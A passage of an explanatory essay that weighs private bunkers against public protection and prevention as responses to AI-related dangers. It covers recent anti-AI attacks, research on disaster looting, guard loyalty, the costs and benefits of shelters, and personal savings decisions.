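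Discontent on this scale does not by itself predict a collapse, or even a riot. Sixty-four per cent of American adults, or about 170 million people, think AI is moving too fast. The figures in ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) imply about 73 incidents nationwide that year, across all motives. Even if all of them had been about AI, that would be one incident for every 2.3 million of those people.

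In *Beyond Misuse*, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage (2026) writes that grievances have tended to turn violent when people see a concrete harm and no legitimate way to put it right. He thinks AI makes redress unusually hard to get. If a program turns down someone's benefits claim, its designers may have made their choices months earlier without ever hearing of the claimant. With nobody obvious to blame, people may direct their anger at whoever is visible, such as a company's chief executive or the councillor who approved a data centre. Veilleux-Lepage offers this as a theory and says he is not forecasting how much violence there will be. The industry may also be making things worse. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that describing disruption as inevitable can make people desperate.

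### Attacks on people and buildings

In September 2025, RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* reported only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. The violence worsened the following spring. On 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 rounds into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

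Four days later, at about 4 a.m., a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outer gate on fire. Within an hour he was at OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, threatening to burn it down, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say the suspect, a 20-year-old, had travelled from Texas to kill Altman. HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home* (2026), which reprints the prosecutors' announcement, adds that he was carrying kerosene and a document listing the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He has pleaded not guilty. New details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

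Five days after the fire at Altman's gate, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby with an envelope bearing an executive's name. He told a guard that he needed to warn someone and that the executive was "going to be killed". The incident ended without violence or an arrest. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) found records of several other threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In September, protesters left graffiti urging people to "burn the data centers", according to *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026). The same month, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) described threats to local officials and arrests at public meetings.

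Other attackers have targeted the power supply. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, reports that an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical sites near Bourges in France on the night of the Indianapolis shooting, cutting power to arms factories. Earlier in the year, a group called Vulkangruppe burned cables in Berlin and left thousands of people without electricity. Lubrano cannot say how fast anti-technology extremism is growing, because nobody has compiled a full database of attacks. He stresses that much of the opposition to data centres is peaceful. The Soufan Center (2026) reported that many groups that worry about AI distanced themselves from the attack on Altman's house.

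More attacks of this kind are very likely. The risk to any one person is small, except for a few famous executives and perhaps some local politicians. Guards and cameras would usually protect them better than a bunker. The attack on Altman's gate took only seconds, so a reinforced basement would have helped only if he had already been inside it. Companies are paying for this kind of security. SpaceX paid Elon Musk's private security firm $4 million in a year, twice what it had paid two years earlier, according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*.

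A panic room is the one kind of shelter that suits this danger. Baxter's *Apocalypse now?* describes a firm that armours bedrooms so the owners can seal themselves in during a burglary. The room has to hold only briefly, until the police arrive.

### Would public order break down?

If AI put many people out of work quickly, riots would be plausible, but most riots are short and local. The Los Angeles riots of 1992, among the deadliest in American history, killed more than 60 people and lasted about six days. In Nepal in 2025, protests over corruption and unemployment brought down the government. Demonstrators set fire to a non-AI data centre in Kathmandu, which disrupted internet access across the country. Nepal had an interim prime minister within days.

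For public anger to turn into a long breakdown of order, police and soldiers would also have to stop working and stay away, probably because food or pay had stopped arriving. An AI-assisted attack on supplies might start this. Bunker buyers tend to assume that neighbours would then turn on one another almost at once, an assumption sociologists have been testing for sixty years.

In 1970, the disaster researchers Enrico Quarantelli and Russell Dynes compared looting after natural disasters with looting in the American riots of the 1960s. Looting was rare after floods and tornadoes. The few looters tended to be outsiders who worked alone and in secret, and residents condemned them. In the riots, local people looted openly in groups, and many of their neighbours approved because they thought the shops' owners deserved it. People whom the public blames for mass unemployment may therefore face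 a greater risk of looting than they would after a natural disaster.

Quarantelli found an exception on the Caribbean island of St Croix, where residents looted on a large scale after Hurricane Hugo wrecked the island in 1989, though mostly from shops rather than homes. He put this down to an unusual mixture of near-total destruction, sharp inequality on an island full of tourists, and a weak police force.

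New York City stayed mostly calm during the blackouts of 1965 and 2003. But during the blackout of July 1977, which came in a heatwave and a deep economic slump, people looted or damaged more than 1,600 shops in a single night. The loss of power was much the same each time, so conditions in the city beforehand must have made much of the difference.

Kathleen Tierney and two colleagues examined press coverage of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Newspapers and broadcasters had described the city as a war zone, but many of the worst stories were false or impossible to confirm. The stories still did harm. Two days after the storm, the mayor moved about 1,500 police officers from rescuing people to stopping looters, and later that week officers shot six unarmed people on a bridge, killing two. Some of the crime was real, and Kelly Frailing and Dee Wood Harper later found that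 the burglary rate had risen sharply. But frightened men with guns were also a serious danger, and a bunker owner who hires a dozen armed guards could face the same risk.

Daniel Aldrich's 2012 book compares how neighbourhoods and villages recovered from four disasters: the Tokyo earthquake of 1923, the Kobe earthquake of 1995, the 2004 tsunami in southern India, and Katrina. Places with strong social ties recovered better, and those ties often predicted recovery better than wealth or the amount of damage did. With Yasuyuki Sawada, he then examined 133 Japanese municipalities that faced the 2011 tsunami, where the share of residents killed ranged from zero to about 10%. The height of the wave mattered, but places with more social capital (trust and connections between residents) also lost fewer people. These are correlations, and close-knit towns may differ from others in ways the data don't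 capture. The likely mechanism is that neighbours check on older residents and help them reach higher ground.

Communities with strong ties can also turn against outsiders. After the 1923 earthquake, false rumours spread in Tokyo that Korean residents were poisoning wells, and vigilantes, police and soldiers murdered thousands of them. Locals might also see a rich newcomer with a walled compound and a private food store as an outsider.

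It is doubtful how far these findings apply to a collapse that lasts for years. In nearly all the disasters these researchers studied, the damage was local, help came from outside and people expected the law to be enforced again. People who share food in the first few days may stop after a few months. During Venezuela's national blackout in March 2019, crowds in Maracaibo, a city already short of food and water, looted about 500 businesses within days.

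The siege of Leningrad lasted almost 900 days and starved hundreds of thousands of people. Soviet police arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism, fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly 2.5 million in the city at the start. The hunger was some of the worst on record, but the state still had police and ration cards. Nobody has good data on a rich country that has gone a year without police or rationing. The research gives strong reason to expect the first weeks to go better than bunker owners fear, but much weaker reason to expect that to last.

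### Who guards the guards

If order fails for a long time, the owner of a large bunker will need armed staff and will have to give them a reason to keep following orders.

This question took up most of Rushkoff's hour with five rich investors in the desert. The head of a brokerage firm had almost finished his underground bunker and asked how to keep authority over his security force after "the event". One of the five had already arranged for a dozen Navy SEALs to come to his compound on his signal, but he could not say how he would pay them once even his cryptocurrency was worthless, or what would stop them from choosing their own leader.

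The men considered putting combination locks on the food and keeping the code to themselves, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or using robots instead of guards, if anyone could build them in time. Rushkoff told them to treat their guards like friends now, and they rolled their eyes.

None of the gadgets would work for long. A secret code gives the guards a reason to keep the owner alive, but not to obey him, and armed guards could force him to reveal it. Sensible guards would demand the code before the door closed, because they could all starve if he died suddenly. They would also have to agree to wear the collars. Robots need no wages, but in a disaster caused by AI, the owner would be trusting his life to the same kind of technology.

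Arithmetic is against the owner too. If his household has *m* members, and the guards and anyone they bring number *g*, then getting rid of his household would make the stores last longer by a factor of

1 + *m*/*g*.

With a family of four and twelve guards, the factor is 1.33, so a year's food would last the guards sixteen months after a mutiny. If each guard brought three relatives, the factor would fall to 1.08, and a mutiny would gain them only about a month of food. The guards would also have their families to think about, and less reason to leave to find them. This is a practical version of Rushkoff's advice, but it requires much more food. Fifty-two people need about 13.5 tonnes of dry food a year, compared with about 4 tonnes for sixteen.

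The BBC article on tech billionaires' preparations recounts a meeting with a former bodyguard of a billionaire who had a bunker. The bodyguard said that in a real catastrophe the security team's first priority would be to eliminate the boss and get in themselves, and he did not seem to be joking. One anonymous man's remark about something he never had to do is poor evidence of what most guards would choose. Rushkoff is likewise the only witness to have described the desert meeting, and he is writing against the people he met. The Conversation's *Doomsday bunkers, Mars and the mindset*, a critical review of his book, accuses him of arguing from guilt by association in another passage. But the risk that guards will turn on their employer doesn't depend on whether either story is accurate. Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered several of the emperors it was supposed to protect, even though the money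 they paid it still had value.

Armed groups sometimes follow a leader without wages, usually because he is kin or because he finds them food and wins their fights. A fund manager might win such a following, but he couldn't rely on his money to do it. The group is more likely to follow an owner who can set a broken leg or repair the water pump.

Private guards are unlikely to turn on their employer in a short crisis. During a six-day riot, a guard still expects next month's salary and knows that he would go to prison for murder. His loyalty weakens only as he stops believing that banks and courts will come back, which becomes more likely the longer the emergency lasts.

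### Neighbours and the journey

A bunker cannot move, and too many people know where it is. Customers of the panic-room firm in Baxter's article ask how few workers need to know about the job. Larry Hall told Osnos that some survivalists had threatened to seize his converted missile silo in Kansas, but he was not worried because he had armed guards and a sniper post. Those defenses might be enough against a gang, but they would be less help against the residents of a county who had run out of food and knew the silo held five years' worth.

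Rushkoff told Baxter that preparing for disaster is "a team sport", because neighbours who aren't surviving will pull you out of your bunker. JC Cole, a former head of the American chamber of commerce in Latvia, reached a similar view after watching the Soviet system fall. He planned farms near New York that would shelter investors behind fences and armed guards, and serve as a model for local farms that could feed the region. He told Rushkoff that he worried less about gangs with guns than about a woman at the end of the drive holding a baby and asking for food. A share cost $3 million, and nobody had invested when Rushkoff wrote about the scheme in 2022.

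Cole kept the location of one of his farms secret, which makes it harder to make friends in the area. Owners have to choose to some extent between hiding a site and having local allies. For a collapse of more than a few weeks, Aldrich's results suggest that allies are more useful than secrecy.

The owner also has to be able to reach the bunker. Ron Hubbard, who sells bunkers, told Baxter that rich clients often prefer several modest ones to one huge one, in case trouble starts when they are in New York and the bunker is in Los Angeles. One of Hall's customers lives in Florida, more than a thousand miles from his flat in the Kansas silo, and thought he would have 48 hours to leave. Dugger described a dinner after the September 2001 attacks at which several very rich guests said they would fly their families to ranches or foreign homes. A sceptic asked whether they would also take the families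 of the pilot and the maintenance crew, and by the end of the evening most of them agreed that they couldn't run.

### Where shelter does help against people

Brief disorder is the simplest case to prepare for. A household with a lockable door and two weeks of food could wait out almost any riot in recent American history. It would not need a blast door or hired guards, who might turn against it.

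Leaving early also works if the destination is already a functioning community, though, as in a pandemic, it is hard to know when to go. Peter Campbell, a New Zealand builder, told Osnos that his American clients usually decided against an underground shelter once they arrived, because they were thousands of miles from the trouble. Their protection came from distance and from a calm country that would let them in.

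A reinforced shelter is worth the money when the danger is bombing. Hubbard's cheapest shelters, at about $20,000, are popular in Israel, where many flats also have a reinforced room for use during rocket attacks. Residents can reach these rooms within about a minute of the siren, are protected there from blast and fragments, and can usually leave the same day. A direct hit can still kill people inside, as an Iranian missile did when it struck a block of flats in Petah Tikva in June 2025. If rivalry over AI led to a war, most people would be safer with a reinforced room in their own building than with a luxurious bunker several hours away.

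### A laboratory under siege

Sutskever's bunker was supposed to protect OpenAI's core scientists from governments that wanted AGI for themselves. Other companies had considered similar protection years earlier. Hall told Osnos that two technology firms had asked him to design a secure site for their data centre, with a safe haven for key staff.

States have attacked laboratories before. In August 1943, nearly 600 British bombers raided Peenemünde, where Germany was developing the V-2 rocket. They aimed partly at the housing estate, to kill the scientists as they slept. Most of the scientists survived, but stray bombs killed hundreds of forced labourers in a nearby camp. Germany then moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, which bombing never put out of action. American ground troops captured the tunnels in April 1945, and the United States brought over many of the leading engineers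 to build rockets.

Iran buried its uranium enrichment plant at Fordow under roughly 80 metres of rock. In June 2025, the United States dropped twelve bombs on it, each weighing more than 13 tonnes. Israel had also killed over a dozen Iranian nuclear scientists, several of them at home, where a buried workplace could not protect them. A shelter for AI researchers would therefore have to house them and their families all the time, starting well before anyone was sure of the danger, and many researchers would probably rather resign.

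The machines would be even harder to protect. The largest AI data centres draw about a gigawatt, over a thousand times as much as a refuge for 150 people that grew its own food under lamps. The site would have to release its heat where satellites could detect it, and an enemy who only wanted to stop the work could attack the transformers outside the bunker.

Moving an AI laboratory underground might even provoke an attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival who seemed close to superintelligence, beginning with espionage and cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. A government that thought this way would see the move as a sign that the laboratory expected to have something worth protecting soon, and the best time to strike would be before the move was finished.

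Bombing is the least likely form of interference with an AI laboratory in peacetime, because it destroys what the attacker may want to own, and an attack on an American or Chinese laboratory could start a war between nuclear powers. Theft is far more likely, because a trained AI model is a set of files that a spy can copy. A laboratory's own government could also take it over with a court order and police. A private bunker could not keep the government out for long, and the company could hardly try, since it would rely on the same government's air defences against foreign bombers.

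A hardened laboratory makes most sense as part of a country's defences, where it has to survive only until the armed forces respond. Its scientists would be safer from missiles, but they would in effect be working for the state, even if their contracts said otherwise. The threat might also come from inside the laboratory. Veilleux-Lepage warns about disillusioned AI researchers who turn on their own projects for reasons of conscience. Los Alamos, where the United States designed the atomic bomb, had fences, armed guards and mail censors, but the Soviet Union still obtained the design of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who lived there.

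## Private shelters, public protection and prevention compared

A household that buys a shelter gets some protection from all of these dangers for the same money, so it makes sense to weigh them together. For each danger, multiply the chance that it happens while the shelter is in working order by the percentage points the shelter would add to an occupant's chance of survival. Then add up the results and multiply by the chance of being inside in time. If danger 1 has probability *p*<sub>1</sub> and the shelter adds *s*<sub>1</sub> points against it, and so on for the others, and if *a* is the chance of getting in, the benefit is

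*a* × (*p*<sub>1</sub>*s*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*s*<sub>2</sub> + …).

The example below uses invented numbers to show how the sum works.

| Danger | Chance | Points the shelter adds | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile superintelligence | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pandemic | 2% | 30 | 0.6 |
| Infrastructure failure | 5% | 2 | 0.1 |
| Unrest | 5% | 0.5 | 0.025 |

The total benefit is about 0.7 percentage points for someone who is certain to be inside, or 0.37 for someone with a 50% chance of getting there. For comparison, an American's lifetime risk of dying in a road crash is about 1%. Protection against the pandemic accounts for more than four-fifths of the benefit, even though the pandemic is the least likely of the four dangers. Superintelligence is five times as likely as the pandemic, but protection against it accounts for only about a hundredth of the benefit.

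Some inputs matter far more than others.

| Change to the example | Benefit with one-in-two access |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 points |
| Hostile superintelligence is 50% likely | 0.39 |
| The shelter adds 5 points against superintelligence | 0.61 |
| The pandemic is 0.2% likely | 0.10 |
| The pandemic is 10% likely | 1.57 |
| The owner is always inside in time | 0.74 |

Someone who becomes much more afraid of superintelligence therefore has almost no more reason to buy a bunker, unless they also think a takeover would leave survivors. Five points is well below the limit of about 26 that Greenblatt's estimates allow. Fear of an engineered pandemic is a much better reason to buy one. But estimates of the worst biological risks differ by a factor of several hundred, so careful people can do this calculation and reach opposite decisions.

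A single figure for access is also too simple. A home cellar is available as soon as a blackout starts, but a pandemic may spread for weeks before anyone knows to hide. If access were certain in a blackout or a riot but only 20% likely in a pandemic, the benefit would fall to 0.25 points.

A shelter should also be compared with cheaper protection. Norman (2026), in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, argues that preparing is worthwhile only in "messy middle" scenarios, where things go badly wrong but one person's precautions still matter. He recommends a reusable respirator for £20 to £40, one or two weeks of food, water and medicine, and better passwords. He also recommends that families agree to confirm any urgent request for money through a second channel, because AI will make impersonation more convincing. All this should take about a week and cost a few hundred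 pounds.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the respirator and supplies add 15 points in a pandemic, 1.5 in an infrastructure failure and 0.3 in unrest, and that people have them within reach nine times out of ten. The benefit is then 0.35 points, almost as much as the shelter's. A household that already had the respirator and supplies would gain only about 0.2 points more from a shelter, since the two would often save the same lives.

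Whether the extra protection is worth the price depends on the same doubtful inputs. If a $63,000 bioshelter and its supplies cut the risk of death by 0.37 percentage points for each member of a family of four, the family would pay about $4.3 million per life saved. American regulators generally accept safety measures that cost up to about $13 million per life saved. The family's cost rises to about $8 million if it already has respirators and supplies, and to $16 million if it has neither but the pandemic is only 0.2% likely. These figures give a saved life the same value whatever happens outside, although survivors might emerge to a world without hospitals.

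### Surviving a catastrophe or preventing it

Norman wants people to return to preventing the disaster after a week of preparation. David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper on prepotent AI, puts prevention first even more firmly, arguing in an essay on resilience that all other efforts are meaningless if humanity goes extinct (Krueger, 2026).

The argument for prevention is strong because prevention protects so many people. If donating the same $63,000 to prevention lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a billion, it would save eight of the eight billion people alive, on average. That is over 500 times as many as the family's bioshelter would save. Even a reduction of one in 500 billion would save slightly more lives than the bioshelter.

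However, donating to prevention would raise the donor's own chance of survival by only a ten-millionth of a percentage point, compared with 0.37 points from buying the shelter. Everyone might be better off if everyone paid for prevention, but each person does best by buying a shelter while others pay for prevention. Buying a shelter also does not necessarily take money from prevention, since most families would otherwise have spent it on a car or a kitchen.

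Attempts at prevention can also do harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, warns in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) that people who go into AI to help usually end up making the systems more powerful. If 55% of such efforts reduced the risk and 45% increased it by the same amount, the average benefit would be a tenth of what a successful effort achieves. This is a reason to choose a project carefully, but it would still leave prevention with a 50-fold advantage over a private shelter as a way to save lives, down from 500-fold.

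Altman and Zuckerberg, who own the best-known shelters, can meaningfully affect prevention because each can delay a model or pay for more safety tests. They can also afford a bunker without giving up anything else, so critics should judge them by how they run their companies rather than by what they spend on shelters.

### Does a bunker make its owner reckless?

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when protected from the consequences. An AI executive with a bunker might release a dangerous system sooner because he expects to survive if it goes wrong. This would happen only if he believed the bunker would save him and that belief changed his decisions at work.

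There is little sign that Altman, Sutskever or Zuckerberg believes a bunker would protect him from superintelligence. Altman said that nothing would help if AGI went wrong, Sutskever was worried about governments, and Zuckerberg has not named any danger. People who think bunkers are useless against AI gain no false sense of safety from owning one. Even an owner who trusted the example's figures would expect a bunker to add only 0.1 points to his chance of surviving a hostile superintelligence, which gives him little reason to take risks.

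Shelters work much better against pandemics. One that raised its owner's chance of surviving a pandemic by 30 percentage points would remove at least 30% of the owner's risk of dying in it. Moral hazard, in which protection makes people more willing to take risks, is therefore most plausible when an executive is deciding whether to release a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Sam Altman's preparations in 2016 were partly for a man-made virus.

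No evidence has come to light that a shelter changed any decision at an AI company, though an executive would be unlikely to admit it. Research on other kinds of protection gives only mixed support to the theory that people take more risks when they are protected. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. But when Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied American seat belt laws in 2003, they found that the laws saved lives and saw no significant sign of riskier driving.

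The few relevant stories about people in AI don't fit the theory well. Musk didn't turn against building AI after he lost faith in Mars as a refuge, and he later helped found OpenAI. "Henry", the researcher who wanted a cheap bioshelter, works at a small safety-focused laboratory and gives a third of his income to AI safety charities, according to Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the Business Insider article. Fear seems to motivate both his preparations and his work on prevention.

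Even without bunkers, executives would suffer only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, because nearly all the victims would be other people. Profit and the fear of falling behind rivals would still push them to take risks. Banning private bunkers would therefore do much less than outside inspection or legal liability to make AI companies careful.

### The Cold War argument about shelters

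During the Cold War, Americans had a similar argument about whether civil defence, meaning shelters and evacuation plans for the public, made nuclear war more likely. President Kennedy asked Congress for $700 million to fund a programme eventually meant to provide shelter space for 180 million people. According to Time, the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, replied that no bunker would let anyone sit quietly through a nuclear attack.

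*The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), by the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described both sides of the debate over civil defence. Supporters believed civil defence would discourage a Soviet attack, because a country that could protect its people could more credibly threaten to strike back. Opponents feared a vigorous programme would persuade people they could survive a nuclear war, which would make leaders more willing to risk one. The Heritage Foundation's *The New Case for Civil Defense* (1984) argued that the danger was unequal protection, since the Soviet Union might be able to limit its losses much better than the United States could.

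Some of the disagreement was about whether the shelters would work at all. In a 1976 debate in Physics Today, Arthur Broyles and Eugene Wigner thought civil defence could be effective, while Sidney Drell thought it cost too much for the protection it gave.

Nobody could settle the dispute by experiment, and the United States never built shelters for most of its people. Leaders sometimes thought about protection when considering force. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Kennedy asked his head of civil defence what could be done for Americans within range of the missiles if he invaded Cuba. That makes the opponents' fear more credible, but it doesn't show that better shelters would have led him to invade.

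A billionaire's bunker would not deter an AI system or a terrorist from attacking everyone else, so the argument for deterrence doesn't apply to it. Government bunkers such as Cheyenne Mountain are a closer comparison, because they protected the people who could start a war and left most of the public exposed. American leaders had such bunkers for decades and never started a nuclear war. This is only mild evidence against moral hazard, because a war would still have cost them their cities, and probably their friends and relatives.

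### The plan to buy Nauru

One proposal shows how unfair a private refuge could be. In July 2023, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sued its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and other former executives to recover money. The lawsuit quotes a memo between his brother Gabriel and an officer of the FTX Foundation, the company's charitable arm, about a plan to buy the Pacific island state of Nauru and build a bunker there for an event in which "50%-99.99% of people die" (Fortune, 2023). The bunker was meant to ensure the survival of most effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The plan also included a laboratory for human genetic enhancement.

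The memo shows that somebody had the idea, but not that Sam Bankman-Fried had heard of it or that anyone tried to carry it out. Newspapers made the plan sound further along.

By Vermeer's estimate, enough people would be left to revive the species even if 99.99% died, so the bunker would not have been needed to save humanity. It might have helped with recovery, but its main effect would have been to change who survived.

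The memo would have given places to members of one movement, many of whom believe that everyone's life matters equally. Jebari's plan to draft citizens at random is much fairer. A planner might reasonably reserve some places for doctors and engineers because of their skills, but that reason doesn't apply to membership in a movement. About 12,000 people already live on Nauru, and any fair plan would have to start with them. The island was also a poor choice because phosphate mining has stripped most of its land and it imports nearly all its food.

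Gabriel Bankman-Fried also ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a group that lobbied for public spending on pandemic prevention, so he evidently supported public protection as well as being interested in a private refuge. The group raised over $22 million in 2021, mostly from his brother, Sam Bankman-Fried. Fortune reported that the lawsuit alleges Sam directed at least $35 million to the group, mostly from accounts that contained customers' money.

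Ordinary stockpiling need not be unfair if people do it early, because buying filters in a quiet year gives factories a reason to make more. People who wait until the first week of an outbreak to buy them may leave nurses without any.

### Protection that everyone can share

In his late 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he compared humanity to a boy at a fork in the road with a bear behind him. The boy can't stand still, but one of the roads leads somewhere terrible.

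Buterin worries that AI could kill everyone, and that people trying to prevent this might give one organisation so much power that nobody could ever escape it. He favours clean air, vaccines and secure software because they make people safer without a world government. In 2024, he put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI at 8% or 9%, down from about 10%, partly because AI progress seemed to have slowed over the previous year, though that reason is less convincing now.

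D/acc favours spending on defences that protect many people and offer little to an attacker. A private bunker is defensive but protects only a few people, while a sensor that detects a new virus can help a whole country. Kokotajlo objects that a hostile AI could act before the defences were ready, which is a reason to fund them soon. The London firm Entrepreneur First based a programme for new companies on Buterin's idea. It paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

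Much larger sums followed in 2026. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research in the years ahead, but has not said how it will divide the money. He compares AI to fire and electricity, which became safer as people added hydrants, insulated wires and building codes.

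Krueger's objection is a serious problem for this comparison. Cities learned from their fires because people outside the burned districts survived to rebuild them, but an extinction would leave no one to learn from it. Still, the two men disagree less than it seems, because one of Zaremba's four areas is keeping AI models under control, which is prevention.

For public protection, the foundation gave $17.2 million to SecureBio, a non-profit that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage and nasal swabs. SecureBio wants to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every three days, a warning eleven days earlier would come when there were about a thirteenth as many infections. The same money would buy bioshelters and supplies for about 270 families. Those families would still need a warning to get inside in time,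 so monitoring would make their shelters more useful too.

The grant pays for a demonstration, and SecureBio expects protecting a whole country to cost significantly more. SecureBio also tests AI models for biological risks, including OpenAI's, which creates a conflict of interest. It has tried to limit this by keeping the testing team's budget and leadership separate, and the grant does not restrict what it can publish.

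Companies often contribute their own products to such programmes instead of cash, so headline figures need some care. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab has up to £300 million in support, but only £100 million is government funding, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing, credits and access to its models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) also promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools, training and support to protect essential services. These tools may help a hospital find flaws in its software, but they don't provide physical equipment such as a spare generator.

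Governments could buy physical protection for similar sums. The British lab is part of a £600 million package for biosecurity, cyber defence and research, according to Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). Snyder-Beattie hopes mass production could bring the price of a good respirator to $10. At that price, one for every person in Britain would cost about £520 million.

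### Savings, debt and where to live

Some people have responded to AI by changing how much they save rather than by modifying their homes. Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, at 28, and planned to have less money each year than the year before, according to Huxiu. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, also stopped, because he couldn't imagine the money sitting untouched until he was 60. The philosopher David Thorstad instead saved more, because AI made the future uncertain. He thinks that like-minded people in the San Francisco area, who read the same forums and listen to the same podcasts, can find it hard to escape an extreme view of AI.

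In *Eleven Practical Ways to Prepare for AGI* (2026), John-Clark Levin argues that people in their thirties or younger will usually do better to spend a dollar now than after 2050. If AGI goes well, he reasons, people will be so rich that their old savings will add little to their lives, and if it goes badly, they may be dead. One reader replied that people should build up capital for the time when nobody will pay for their work.

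The reader has found a gap in Levin's argument. Savings could matter more than ever if AI takes most jobs but governments share little of the wealth. They would also matter if AI turned out to be no more disruptive than the internet. Money that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about 5.5-fold in 35 years. Even with a 50% chance of being useless by then, $1,000 saved at 30 would be worth an average of about $2,760 at 65, in today's prices. That chance would have to exceed 82% before the average fell below $1,000. This calculation counts dollars rather than enjoyment, so someone who badly wants to travel while young could reasonably save somewhat less.

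Mowshowitz recommends keeping plans that would work if life stayed fairly normal, even though he thinks AI is very likely to end in disaster. He recalls that RAND's nuclear war planners famously saved nothing for retirement because they expected to die before then in a war that never came. Americans can also withdraw retirement savings early in about a week, for a 10% penalty plus tax, so the money is still available in an emergency. He finds that living as if there were no future soon loses its appeal, and he would still have children.

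This is good advice because someone who saves for retirement and then dies in a catastrophe has given up only a few holidays, while someone who spends everything and survives may face decades of poverty.

Advice on borrowing is more divided. Mowshowitz warns against any large debt except a mortgage, because a borrower who gets the date wrong could run out of money just before it would be most useful. Todd (2024), in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, also recommends large savings, but thinks long-term fixed-rate debt could pay off in an AI boom. An ordinary fixed-rate mortgage is consistent with both views, provided the borrower could keep paying after losing a job.

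Moving abroad is harder to reverse, and the best destination depends on the danger. Todd suggests citizenship in a country likely to control the wealth from AGI, which at present probably means the United States. But a country with the leading AI laboratories would also be a likely target in a war over them. New Zealand is much safer in a pandemic, though its citizens might get little of that wealth. A move makes most sense for people who would be happy to live in the new place anyway, because they would already be there when trouble started and would have had years to get to know their neighbours.
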